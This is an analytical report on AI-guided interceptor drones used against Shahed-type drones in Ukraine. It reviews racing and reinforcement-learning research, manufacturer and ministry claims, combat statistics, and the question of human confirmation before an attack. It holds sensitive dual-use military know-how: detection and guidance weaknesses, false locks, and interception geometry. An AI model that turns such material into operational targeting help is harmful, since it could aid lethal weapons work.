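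The team trained several versions of the network, and the faster ones crashed more. The version that won the 2025 time trial clearly outpaced the human champions, but it completed five of seven flights. In both crashes, hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its measuring range, and its false readings corrupted the drone's estimate of its own position. After the team corrected for this fault, the remaining three flights succeeded. The most reliable version completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development work or hardware. But its best time was about 23 seconds, roughly what two human pilots needed in their quarter-finals.

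An interceptor destroys itself when it hits its target, so a crash after the hit does not matter. A defender might reasonably accept a fast program that fails two times in seven if there is time to launch a second interceptor. Two independent attempts, each with a 71 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once in 92 per cent of cases. But failures are often not independent. If low sun blinds one interceptor's camera, it will probably blind the next one's too.

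### What a known track conceals

The Delft software worked out where the drone was by comparing the gate corners in each picture with their positions on a map. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), another paper on the competition, shows that every gate on the course was identical. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the gates' rectangular shape, while people adapt to other shapes without training.

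Their drone coped well with bad images. In some flights, electrical interference from another component spoiled the camera's images, and the drone completed the course with half of them corrupted. On another flight it travelled more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate before hitting the next. It could do this because the gates were stationary, so the software only had to predict the drone's own movement. An interceptor that loses sight of its target also has to predict the movement of an aircraft that someone else is steering.

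The race winner also could not detect other drones, which is what an interceptor most needs to do. In a separate event with four autonomous drones on the track at once, it took off first, caught up with the slower ones, flew into one of them and finished third.

Simulation predicted the drone's speed well, and all versions had average simulated times close to their real ones. It was a poor guide to crashes. All versions completed about 90 per cent of their simulated flights, but the simulator didn't reproduce the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. Interception research depends even more on simulation, because few teams can afford to ram hundreds of aircraft in tests.

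### A learned interceptor in real flight

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, October 2026) describes the most complete public test of an autonomous interceptor in real flight. The researchers built a small fixed-wing interceptor with a single camera in its nose and flew it at Valkenburg airfield in the Netherlands. A detection program draws a box around anything in the video that it classifies as a drone. A second program uses successive boxes to estimate the target's position and speed, and a neural network uses that estimate to set the throttle and control surfaces.

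This arrangement is weakest at judging distance. One camera cannot measure distance directly, so the software estimates it from the width of the box and an assumed wingspan of 1.7 metres. An airliner with a 34-metre wingspan, 2 kilometres away, would fill a box as wide as the intended target would at 100 metres.

#### Against two classical methods in simulation

In simulation, the researchers compared the learned controller with proportional navigation, the collision-course rule explained earlier, and with pure pursuit, which keeps the nose pointed at the target. All three used the same simulated camera, and an attempt counted as a success if the interceptor came within 3 metres of the target. The main comparison covered 48,384 simulated engagements of rising difficulty.

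The learned controller did best in most conditions, particularly against targets that manoeuvred hard. It intercepted 78 per cent of the fastest-accelerating targets, compared with 62 per cent for pure pursuit and 54 per cent for proportional navigation. Pure pursuit did better against a target flying straight at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), succeeding in 91.8 per cent of cases compared with 70.2 per cent for the learned controller. That speed was partly outside the range used to train the network, and it is less than half the cruising speed of a Geran-2.

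The direction of approach made the biggest difference. The learned controller succeeded in 83.3 per cent of engagements from behind, 57.6 per cent head-on and 47.2 per cent at 45 degrees. Pure pursuit succeeded in 34 per cent of head-on engagements. The change of angle affected proportional navigation least, and it beat the learned controller at 45 degrees. The network had trained mainly on tail chases, so these figures may reflect its training more than the limits of learned controllers in general. They are still a concern for defenders who need head-on attacks to reach jet drones.

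Proportional navigation was also handicapped by the interceptor's camera, which was fixed to the airframe and had a view of only 60 degrees. Missiles that use this method usually carry a sensor that swivels to stay on the target. When the researchers gave every controller a perfect camera with a 180-degree view, proportional navigation improved enough to slightly outperform the learned controller with the ordinary camera in the hardest stages. Performance therefore depended in good part on keeping the target in view. The researchers also tuned the classical controllers by hand and never flew them, so the evidence for the learned controller's advantage comes only from simulation.

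#### Twenty flights against virtual and real targets

In the first flights with the whole system, the interceptor struggled to keep a moving aircraft in view, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a failure came from the steering or the detection. To separate the two, they gave the software a virtual target. A program calculated where an aircraft at given coordinates would appear in the picture and drew the detection box there while the real interceptor flew.

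In six runs at a stationary virtual target, the interceptor passed through it five times. In two of those, the pilot switched the controller off just before the aircraft reached the target, and it coasted through. In the remaining run, the interceptor turned away about 70 metres short. In eight runs at a virtual target moving at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), it came within 3 metres four times, including once within 0.3 metres. Two runs missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres. The researchers broke off the other two because the interceptor was steering away from the target, probably after its distance estimate had gone wrong.

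The real target was a second aircraft of the same type, which flew a rectangular circuit at a height of 90 metres while its pilot added evasive turns. The researchers assumed a speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when they reconstructed its path. An operator aimed the interceptor by hand, checked on the video that the software had detected the target, and handed control to the software. Shortly before the aircraft would have collided, both pilots took over and steered them apart.

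The researchers count three of the six engagements as successful interceptions, which is generous by their own 3-metre standard. The target's flight recorder had failed, so they used the target's size in the video to estimate distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The interceptor's software estimated 3, 4 and 6 metres. In the last two cases, the aircraft probably came closer than the video estimates, because the interceptor passed underneath the target, where the view was no longer clear. Nobody knows how many runs would have been hits, because the pilots stopped each one early to save the aircraft.

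The first of the six engagements failed because the software detected a bird or some other aircraft, and the operators, looking at the same video, mistook it for the target and switched the controller on. The interceptor then pursued the wrong object in what looked like a normal run. Six seconds in, it had had no detection for 3.7 seconds, yet it kept flying towards the predicted position. The researchers regard this persistence as a strength because it lets the software find a real target again after a gap. In crowded airspace, it also means that the interceptor can keep chasing a false target after the object has disappeared from the picture. Operator confirmation is supposed to guard against such errors, but it failed here even though the operators were trained, the target was slow and no one was shooting.

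#### Where detection failed

The detection program was less robust than the researchers had expected. It performed worst when the interceptor approached from behind and the background was not clear, because the target then showed only a very thin profile. Yet approaching from behind had the highest success rate in simulation, and it leaves a person the most time to confirm the target.

During another successful run, the software's distance estimate jumped from 12 metres to 54 and then fell to 4. The researchers suspect that it locked onto false objects in between. They had trained the controller with noise and gaps in detection, but not with birds, clouds or other aircraft that the detector might mistake for the target. The controller can't distinguish the target from a wrong object, because it receives both as boxes.

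#### Imperfect training and unexplained behaviour

After the flights, the researchers discovered that their training simulator had made turning about twice as hard as it really was. The controller still worked in the air, so a learned program can tolerate fairly large errors in its model of the aircraft. But it was the only one that succeeded in flight out of more than 120 the team had trained, with varying success in simulation. Another controller chosen for its simulated results might have performed worse in the air.

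Two of the controller's behaviors show how flight differs from training. Every training engagement ended at interception, but real flights continued, and after passing through a virtual target the interceptor turned sharply to bring it back into view. The aircraft also swung its nose from side to side throughout the approach, less and less as the estimated distance shrank. The researchers tested several explanations, including that the motion helped the interceptor find a lost target again, but rejected or failed to confirm each one. The swinging did no obvious damage, but engineers will find it hard to predict when it will stop without knowing why it happens.

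### Other interception flights

Multicopters speed up by tilting forward, which can push the target out of the picture if the camera is fixed to the body. Fixed-wing aircraft largely avoid this problem. *ISB-NMPC* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that predicts half a second ahead and balances closing speed against keeping the target in view. In 30 simulated trials, it caught the target 26 times and kept it visible for 99 per cent of the time. A rival method that closed faster lost sight of the target for much of the flight and caught it only twice.

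Those trials tested steering alone, because the software received the target's exact position. The outdoor flights used the camera. In one, the interceptor detected a nearly stationary, 30-centimetre-wide object from about 150 metres away and reached 17 metres per second on the way to it. In another, it chased a target towed by a second drone at about 5 metres per second. The researchers present these flights as demonstrations and give no success rate for them.

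A 30-centimetre object at 150 metres appears the same size as a 3-metre drone at 1,500 metres, so the first sighting at 800 metres assumed in the earlier time calculations is plausible for a sharp camera in clear air. Haze, cloud and vibration would shorten that distance.

Skilled FPV pilots chasing an agile target keep it closely centred from side to side but let it drift up and down in the picture, which leaves the aircraft freer to accelerate. In *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned that habit into a guidance rule for a four-rotor drone with a small wing. They report outdoor interceptions of unpredictably moving targets from as far as 138 metres. They counted an interception only when the camera touched the target, which is a much stricter test than coming within a 3-metre radius.

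Some research described as interception has little bearing on combat. In *A General Purpose Method for Robotic Interception of Non-Cooperative Dynamic Targets* (2025), Patel, Tevere and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had a drone land on a moving vehicle. The vehicle carried a printed marker from which a camera can read position and orientation directly, and a Shahed will not carry such a marker.

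| Test | Target speed | How the software located the target | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, virtual fixed target | 0 | Calculated image without gaps | 6 flights | 5 passes through the target |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, virtual moving target | 29 km/h | Calculated image without gaps | 8 flights | 4 within 3 m |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, real aircraft | about 54 km/h (assumed) | Onboard camera | 6 flights | 3 counted as successes, at an estimated 3.3 to 8.1 m |
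| Hong and colleagues, simulation | up to 18 km/h | Exact position supplied | 30 simulated trials | 26 interceptions |
| Hong and colleagues, outdoors | nearly still; about 18 km/h | Onboard camera | 2 scenarios | No success rate |

The tests with the highest success rates in the table did not require the software to find the target. The samples are also small. Four successes in eight flights are consistent with a true success rate between about 22 and 78 per cent, and even 26 successes in 30 are consistent with a rate between roughly 70 and 95 per cent.

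### How far the results carry over to combat

Software's steering advantage probably carries over from racing to interception. Human pilots react no faster to a Geran-2 than to a race gate, and a program that corrects its course dozens of times a second will handle a sudden turn better, provided it can detect the target. Racing software has flown through 1.5-metre openings on a course where it reached 102 km/h. An interceptor chasing a Geran-2 at 350 km/h closes at 165 km/h, which is faster but of the same order. A head-on approach at 650 km/h is far faster than anything in these experiments.

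The interception results carry over less well because the targets were slow. Van Hamersveld and colleagues describe their work as a response to Shahed-type drones, but their target was a model aircraft flying at under a third of a Geran-2's cruising speed. Their interceptor reached at most about 40 metres per second (144 km/h), too slow to catch a Geran-2 from behind.

Gaps in detection are much more serious at higher speeds. In one of the successful Valkenburg runs, the software lost the target for 1.7 seconds and recovered. In that time, an interceptor chasing a Geran-2 from behind at 350 km/h would close 78 metres, about a tenth of the 800 metres at which it first detects the target. In a head-on approach with a closing speed of 650 km/h, it would close 307 metres, and the gap would use up more than a third of the 4.4 seconds available. If the target began turning at 10 metres per second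 squared when the gap started, it would be 14 metres from its predicted path when the gap ended.

None of these flights took place under hostile jamming, which a later section covers. Jamming would affect a remote pilot and an onboard program differently, so testing without it could bias a comparison of the two in either direction.

There is also no direct comparison of software and human pilots in interception. Van Hamersveld and colleagues tested their controller against two guidance laws, and Hong and colleagues tested theirs against three other programs. Neither group had a skilled pilot fly the same interceptor at the same target. So far, the claim that software intercepts better than people is inferred from two separate findings, that software can outfly champion pilots around fixed gates and that it can sometimes steer close to a slow aircraft. A fair trial would randomly assign pilots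 and software to identical attacks, use targets at Shahed speed, and count misses and false locks for both.

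## What combat use in Ukraine shows

Ukrainian crews have brought down thousands of drones with interceptors, but nobody has run a controlled trial of them in combat. Most public claims about the results come from people with a stake in them, such as manufacturers and Brave1, which both supports developers and verifies hits. Crews have less reason to overstate how well the equipment works, but each crew knows only its own zone. Reporters see demonstrations more often than raids, and independent analysts can count only the videos that military units publish.

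### The P1-SUN Long

Pilots fly SkyFall's ordinary P1-SUN interceptor by hand. The newer P1-SUN Long has software that detects targets and can take over the chase. Maria Varenikova of the *New York Times* described a test flight in June 2026. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026) reprints her report.

In a pine forest in central Ukraine, a team launched a lightweight replica of a Shahed, and a pilot flew an interceptor after it by remote control. The software detected the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on his screen. He kept flying until he could make out its shape. At that point he handed the chase over to the software and stopped steering. The interceptor closed in on its own, and when it was within striking distance he ordered the attack with the press of a button.

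In this operator-confirmed engagement, the pilot also decided when to hand the chase over to the software, and he waited until he could recognise the target himself. The software's early detection showed him where to look, which is useful when the target is a speck against the sky.

Varenikova's account is good evidence of how the pilot and the software shared the work, but weak evidence of how often the system hits, because SkyFall chose the time, place and target, and the crew knew when the replica would take off.

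SkyFall itself went further at Eurosatory, an arms fair in Paris, where it said that the software can lock onto targets up to 1 km away, depending on the camera, and detects them "faster than the human eye", according to Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* (2026). At the ordinary P1-SUN's top speed of 310 km/h, a pilot who first saw a Geran-2 at that distance would have nearly half a minute before catching it from behind. The forest flight fits the claim about the human eye, but SkyFall trains both pilots and software and could time them on the same footage, and it gave no such figures.

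SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions because it couldn't fly enough replicas, according to Varenikova. It also used simulations and a device that imitates a Shahed's heat signature. Real footage shows targets as an interceptor's camera records them, including the blur and bad light of a chase. But almost all interception footage has a Shahed in it, so software can learn from it what a Shahed looks like and still mistake a bird or a friendly aircraft for one. That kind of error spoiled one of the test flights at Valkenburg.

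SkyFall counts dozens of AI-assisted hits on Shahed-type drones since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall. A month after the forest test, a spokesperson said the ordinary P1-SUN had downed more than 5,500 Shaheds, which Reuters could not immediately verify (Bryan-Low (2026), in *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones*). Even 99 AI-assisted hits would be less than 2 per cent of that number. At least for this manufacturer, human pilots therefore made the overwhelming majority of interceptions up to the summer of 2026. Few of the new AI-assisted drones had yet flown, so these totals don't show that the software is worse than the pilots.

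### The one-click system from MaXon

MaXon Systems, a start-up in Kyiv, developed the system that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes as 95 per cent automated. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced it on 8 June 2026 without naming the developer, but the trade press soon identified the company. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on an interview that MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, gave to Defender Media.

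The operator presses one button to launch the interceptor, a small fixed-wing aircraft. It climbs to a set height by itself and waits there. The operator then selects a target on a radar screen and presses Start. The operator can choose the speed and method of approach, but the interceptor flies to the target on autopilot, using ground beacons and its own sensors instead of satellite navigation. Near the target, software from an unnamed Dutch company detects the Shahed, follows it and steers the interceptor into it.

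Many Ukrainian developers had already automated that last stretch. The head sergeant of an anti-drone platoon, call sign "Pegasus", told Defender Media that the harder problem is getting the interceptor to the target area and into a position where terminal guidance can work. He doesn't work for MaXon, so his opinion is some independent support for its approach. The aircraft can stay up for 70 minutes, and waiting in the air also removes the launch delay, which the earlier calculations showed to be a serious disadvantage.

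#### Which decision stays human

Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes a one-click engagement, in which a person chooses the target from a radar track and orders the attack before the interceptor's camera has detected anything. The software then has to recognise the object as a Shahed.

Accounts differ on what the operator can do later. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* reports that the operator can cancel the attack at any moment. *Ukraina wdraża dron oparty na AI, który autonomicznie zestrzeliwuje rosyjskie Shahedy* (2026), from the Polish business site Forsal.pl, reports that the operator takes over once the software locks on and then detonates the warhead, which would make it an operator-confirmed engagement. Forsal.pl is probably mistaken, since Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that the system tracks and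 engages the drone autonomously, and Solntsev's account doesn't mention this step either. The difference matters because if the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead in UNITED24 Media's version but not in Forsal.pl's.

#### What "95 per cent" measures

The ministry applies the 95 per cent figure to the cycle from launch to destruction, which suggests that software performs 95 per cent of the steps in an interception, but it doesn't list those steps. Defence Blog instead reports that the Kharkiv test "showed 90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor manual corrections. According to Forsal.pl's *Ukraińcy znaleźli sposób na roje Shahedów*, operators corrected the route in some cases, but the whole process was automatic in 95 per cent of cases.

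The 95 per cent figure is not a hit rate. If it is the share of interceptions that were automatic, the smallest sample that gives exactly 95 per cent is 19 out of 20. Solntsev claims only "several" confirmed kills, so either the test included many attempts that didn't end in a kill, in which case the hit rate would be interesting to know, or the percentage is an impression.

#### What the Kharkiv trial establishes

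Based on the trial, the system has probably brought down at least one Shahed in combat. Brave1 released video of an interception, the ministry confirmed it, and the press named the military unit, the 12th Separate Special Purpose Center. This is more evidence than most manufacturers can show. But the ministry, Brave1 and MaXon all wanted the project to succeed, and none of them published the number of launches, the weather or the strength of jamming.

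Reports differ on basic facts. Euromaidan Press mentions one Shahed, while Solntsev mentions several. DroneXL (2026) dates the first combat interceptions to 8 June, but according to UNITED24 Media, Brave1 had already reported the trial on 22 May. The minister probably announced it on 8 June.

The trial also doesn't show how the system would perform against jet drones. Its interceptor chases targets at 200 to 250 km/h and can reach 300 km/h for a few minutes, which is enough to catch a Geran-2. MaXon says it is working on upgrades to catch the faster drones.

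### Merops, an American comparison

The United States sent its own interceptor, Merops, to Ukraine in 2024 and later to the Middle East to protect American forces, according to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*. Its operators also tested it in Poland in November 2025. A pilot guides Merops until the target is in visual range, and then the drone flies the final phase of the interception autonomously, according to DroneXL. So it automates less than MaXon's system, and its pilot has a chance to see the target before the software takes over. DroneXL does not specify whether the pilot must also order the final attack.

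DroneXL reports a "confirmed" hit rate of 95 per cent for Merops in Ukraine, without naming who confirmed it. The figure applies only after the pilot has brought the drone into visual range, which Pegasus considers the harder part. If pilots managed that on 60 per cent of flights, a number chosen only for illustration, 57 per cent of launched drones would hit a target. MaXon's 95 per cent measures something different, the share of the work that software does.

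### Jet drones from June to November

Official numbers all show a steep rise in Russia's use of jet drones in the summer of 2026, but the counts differ. Harasym and colleagues give about 350 for June, while military data that Reuters saw, reported in The Straits Times, show about 450. The Reuters figure covers every drone that flew at between 240 and 500 km/h, so it may include models that the other count leaves out. In The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), an Air Force spokesman said July's number was five times June's. Depending on the June count, that means 1,750 to 2,250 drones, more than the 1,500 that Harasym and colleagues give for July.

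There are also autumn figures for how many drones the defences stopped. UNN's *Mass deployment of interceptor drones in Ukraine expected within a few months* includes President Zelenskyy's figures for September. Katola's *From laser to F-16 cannon* (2026) reports that a third got through in October. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives the General Staff's figures for a week in late November.

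| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Shot down or suppressed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 350–450 | no figure | Harasym and colleagues; The Straits Times |
| July | about 1,500 | no figure | Harasym and colleagues |
| August | about 2,850 | no figure | The Straits Times |
| 1–26 September | over 2,730 | over 1,500 (55%) | UNN |
| October | no figure | about two-thirds | Katola |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 (77%) | UA.News |

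The defences clearly improved, but the percentages make the improvement look larger than it was for people on the ground. Russia launched about 105 jet drones a day in September and 161 a day in the November week. The number that got past the defences fell from about 47 a day to 36, a drop of less than a quarter. Jets made up only about 60 per cent of the drones launched that week, but *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jets got through, compared with roughly 70 other drones.

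It is unknown how much of the improvement came from interceptor drones. On 3 November, the defences stopped 56 of 74 jet drones. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that better-organised interceptors explain this result, but acknowledges that Ukraine had not disclosed its methods. Katola's article describes six ways of bringing down jet drones that Ukraine showed within 13 days, including a laser and an F-16 fighter's cannon, so other weapons may also have contributed.

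Fighter jets had been intercepting much of the drone traffic. In a study summarised in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026), Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that they had destroyed well over 2,500 Geran and Gerbera drones since 2025. He warns that the jets can't sustain so many flying hours. In September, crews were also running short of air-to-air missiles and using cannon instead, which exposes the jets to debris from the drones.

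### The July trial and what came after

Ukraine's military invited a large group of manufacturers to the July test, where many new interceptors proved hard to control at speeds sometimes above 400 km/h and some crashed, according to two anonymous Reuters sources. Neither source gave a number of aircraft or crashes. Their account is more believable than most claims of success, because people close to a programme gain little from reporting its failures. But it doesn't settle whether pilots or software should steer. Reuters doesn't say which was flying the aircraft that crashed, and either would struggle to control an airframe that becomes unstable at 400 km/h. Another source, from the drone industry, complained that some prototypes were too large and slow to deploy in the short time available, which better guidance wouldn't fix.

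In September Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of the 3rd Army Corps, wrote that Ukraine had "completely screwed up the initiative again" on jet drones. Cherevashenko, the deputy Air Force commander, was more hopeful and expected effective, cheap weapons against them soon, including both guided missiles and drones.

Borys Dolyna, who commands a company of interceptor crews, told Reuters that Ukraine could sometimes hit certain jet drone models when they slowed to manoeuvre. A hit on a "500 km/h drone" may therefore have happened at 300 km/h, which fits the gap between cruising and maximum speeds described earlier. Dolyna warned that Russia was fitting drones with sensors that detect an approaching object and make the drone speed up, which would remove this opportunity.

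By then several manufacturers had begun to report hits with faster interceptors:

| Interceptor | Reported result or status in 2026 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| P1-SUN JetKiller | more than a dozen jet drones by 21 July | SkyFall |
| Sting S | ten Geran-5s by September | Wild Hornets |
| Griffen | one propeller-driven Shahed, in May | Firebolt Engineering |
| Faster version of the Bullet | over 400 km/h; still in development in July | General Cherry |
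| Alexa Spatium | in service from 21 August | Ministry of Defence |

For every hit reported in this table, the source is the company that makes the interceptor. The claims may well be true. Two rival manufacturers claimed hits, and Zelenskyy announced successful tests in September without naming the interceptors. But the claims are better judged by whether they come with evidence others can examine.

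SkyFall gave Interfax-Ukraine video of the JetKiller's first hit on a Geran-5 (*SkyFall's P1-SUN JetKiller interceptor destroys Russian Geran-5 jet-powered drone*). A crew from Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, controlled the interceptor remotely. *P1-SUN 'JetKiller' interceptor destroyed Russian 'Geran-5' jet* notes that the footage begins with the final stage of the hunt. Like other videos of hits, it leaves out any earlier misses, and it doesn't show how fast the target was flying.

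The second hit, in early October, is more informative about tactics. 24 Канал's *Бійці Lasar's Group за допомогою P1-SUN JetKiller вже вдруге збили реактивний дрон* describes a video in which the two aircraft approach on crossing courses and the Geran-5 passes through the interceptor's field of view. The JetKiller is too slow to catch a cruising Geran-5 from behind, so a successful interception should look like this. The pilot then "confirmed" the hit, which in the Ukrainian wording could mean that he ordered the strike or that he reported it afterwards. The JetKiller has AI terminal guidance, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian defense firm Skyfall unveils new 'JetKiller' interceptor drone* (2026), but the description of the video doesn't make clear whether the pilot or the AI steered in the last second.

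Ukraine's supply of fast interceptors was also limited. Zelenskyy told the *Financial Times* in early October that Ukraine was testing five models and could make about 400 of one of them by the end of the month, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was building around 3,000 jet drones a month. If each of those 400 interceptors had hit a different drone, they would have stopped about one in seven or eight of a month's output. Zelenskyy blamed shortages of engines and money. The limited supply is also why a Ukrainian lawmaker argued in November that stopping the fastest drones requires missiles as well as interceptors (Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*).

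### Whether full autonomy arrived in 2026

Ukrainian developers and officials talked about full autonomy throughout 2026, but they meant different things by it. Brave1 wanted "fully autonomous interception" in which people still choose the target, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. SkyFall ultimately wants to go beyond this kind of one-click engagement, with drones that detect, identify and attack targets independently. It said in June that it was testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack.

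In July the news site RBC-Ukraine presented the LITAVR as the world's first fully autonomous multicopter interceptor, able to take off and chase a target on its own (*В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів*, 2026). Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) reports that a drone of that name was already in combat use by September. It doesn't specify which mode crews used, so they may not have used the fully autonomous one.

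In September, another manufacturer, WIY Drones, announced an "autonomous" interceptor that still needs a pilot to complete the attack. The drone takes off, navigates to the right area and recognises the target by itself, then the pilot confirms the target and detonates the warhead by hand. LB.ua's *WIY Drones представила автономну систему перехоплення повітряних цілей* (2026) reports that automatic detonation had passed the company's internal tests but still needed work. Once it is ready, the operator will choose the target and supervise the mission.

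None of these systems had publicly demonstrated full autonomy in combat by the end of November, if that means software that selects its own targets and attacks them without approval. MaXon's was the most advanced system with a documented combat result, and a person selects each of its targets. Developers had made much more progress on the weaker goal of automating everything after a person selects the target.

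Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, gave a different impression in May, when he told The War Zone that Ukraine sometimes keeps a human "in the loop" but mostly "on the loop", so that people can cancel decisions but the system needn't wait for them. He said hits on Shaheds are much more frequent that way, but gave no data. Taken literally, this describes supervised autonomy as the normal practice. But a month later SkyFall counted only dozens of AI-assisted hits among thousands, and most interceptors had a pilot at the controls. Hrytseniuk was probably speaking only about systems with AI guidance, and he may have counted one-click engagements as "on the loop" because the operator can cancel them.

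Automatic launch would put the most pressure on human selection of targets. DroneXL pointed out that nobody had said on the record what happens when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can approve attacks one by one. SkyFall and Ukrainian commanders insisted that a person confirm each kill. Varenikova concluded that this requirement had become an ethical limit rather than a technical one. That seems right for steering and detonation but is less certain for identification, because no public test has measured how often the software attacks the wrong target.

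### Why a commander might want more crews first

Varshava, the commander in the Darknode battalion, prioritizes more crews and an all-weather interceptor over automation, and the results up to the summer support him. Human pilots achieved nearly all of SkyFall's claimed hits, and a crew of two holds the national record. More crews would also help in zones where several drones arrive at once. Even an advanced interceptor can't protect a zone that lacks a trained crew or a radar to direct it.

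SkyFall draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. Its head of autonomy told Varenikova that the company could make 50,000 interceptors a month, and that finding enough skilled pilots was the bigger difficulty. If an operator who only selects targets needs much less training than a pilot, automation could provide more crews. Neither SkyFall nor MaXon has given training times that would test this.

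In trials in 2025, MaXon's staff noticed that ordinary interceptors did well on clear days with a skilled pilot and much worse otherwise. Solntsev argues that automatic flight removes the dependence on what a pilot can see. That is probably true on the way to the target, when the interceptor flies on radar data and beacons. In the last stretch, though, the software has to detect the Shahed with the interceptor's own sensor, and cloud can hide the target from that too. Varshava's two priorities therefore remain sensible even if automation eventually prevails. Because engines and money are short, each could also compete with automation for the same budget.

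Bronk favours spending on helicopters and propeller aircraft with machine guns, which he considers much more affordable and sustainable than fighters for stopping large numbers of attack drones. He does not compare them with interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars.

### Attempts, false locks and fair comparisons

#### How many launches a hit takes

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited interceptors with hitting more than 2,100 air targets in April, according to Gwara Media, and more than 3,500 drones in May, according to UNN. Neither total comes with a count of interceptors launched. Hrytseniuk said in May that Ukraine could make more than 2,000 interceptors a day, or 62,000 a month, which would be about 18 for every drone brought down that month. The actual number of attempts per hit may be far lower, because production may fall short of capacity and many interceptors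 go into storage or training. The official figures are consistent with either two attempts per hit or ten.

The cost of defence depends on how many attempts each hit takes. At $3,500 per interceptor, hitting a Shahed costs $7,000 if it takes two attempts. If it takes ten, the cost is $35,000, about what Russia pays for the Shahed.

The War Zone asked Hrytseniuk whether the defenders had used more than 1,000 interceptors against a recent attack. He declined to give details, but said that all the defences together had hit 97 per cent of the Shaheds. There are good military reasons for the secrecy, since Russia could use a miss rate to plan its raids. But air defence as a whole can have a high success rate even when each interceptor has a low one, if crews launch several at each target and other weapons stop the remaining drones.

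Hrytseniuk also said that interceptors destroy the majority of Shaheds. Russia launched nearly 7,500 long-range drones in May, according to a researcher quoted by The Kyiv Independent, so Syrskyi's total of 3,500 for that month would be slightly under half. Some of the 3,500 may have been reconnaissance drones, which would lower the share, and many of the 7,500 were decoys, which could raise the share among real Shaheds. The totals therefore can't confirm Hrytseniuk's claim, though it might be true.

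#### What published videos leave out

Videos of hits can easily mislead, as an independent count shows. For Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones*, an author working with analyst Andrew Perpetua's open-source group found 22,054 published interceptions of winged drones. Of these, 1,257 were of long-range Shahed types, and only ten were of jet-powered ones. The author concluded that jets made up about 0.045 per cent of the threat.

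That percentage is ten divided by 22,054, and most of the 22,054 were other kinds of drone, so it doesn't measure the jets' share of Shaheds. Among the Shahed types, jets made up 0.8 per cent, but in April Cherevashenko had put them at 15 to 20 per cent of the Shaheds that Russia launched. If interceptors had hit jets as often as other Shaheds, and units had published the videos equally often, a 15 per cent share would have produced about 189 jet interceptions instead of ten. Part of the gap may come from earlier months, when Russia used fewer jets, or from videos that units withheld. The rest suggests that interceptors rarely caught jets, so the ten videos are better evidence that jets are hard to intercept than that they are a small threat.

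They do support the author's other conclusion, that existing interceptors could bring down jet drones at cruising speed, because one genuine video is enough to show that this is possible.

Russia publishes selected videos as well. One purports to show a single ZALA Z-61 reconnaissance drone evading 16 Ukrainian interceptors. Defence24 believes it combines recordings from several drones, places and times, and notes that the clips usually end just as the interceptor reaches the Z-61. Some of those attacks may have hit. A Ukrainian video that starts shortly before impact and a Russian one that ends at that point can lead viewers to opposite conclusions about equally successful interceptors.

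#### Wrong targets

None of the manufacturers or officials quoted here gave a rate of false locks. These errors are also the least likely to appear in published footage, because a unit has no reason to release video of its interceptor chasing a bird and strong reasons to withhold video of it hitting a friendly aircraft.

A clean record so far would be only weak evidence that false locks are rare. An AI-guided interceptor that had made 50 attacks without one could still have a true false-lock rate of almost 6 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At May's scale of 3,500 interceptions a month, a rate of one in a thousand would produce three or four false locks a month. Their seriousness would depend on what else was flying and whether a person noticed in time.

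#### Pilots and software under the same conditions

Even if Ukraine published hit rates for both piloted and AI-assisted flights, a comparison would be easy to misread. Crews choose which interceptor to send, and they may save the AI-assisted ones for bad weather or difficult targets. The table uses invented numbers to show how that could reverse the result.

| | Clear sky | Cloud | All flights |
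|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 48 hits in 80 flights (60%) | 4 in 20 (20%) | 52 in 100 (52%) |
| AI-assisted | 14 hits in 20 flights (70%) | 24 in 80 (30%) | 38 in 100 (38%) |

The AI-assisted interceptor is better in both clear sky and cloud, but it looks much worse overall because it flew mostly in cloud. The opposite bias is just as possible, since a manufacturer that tests a new system on clear nights with its best crew will get an inflated average.

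Ukraine could correct much of this without a formal experiment. Brave1 already collects a video for each verified hit. If crews also logged every launch that missed, along with the weather, the target type and who was steering, analysts could compare similar launches. The log would also need to include attacks that a person called off, because those are the only direct evidence that human confirmation prevents mistakes.

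## How jamming, evasion and weather affect reliability

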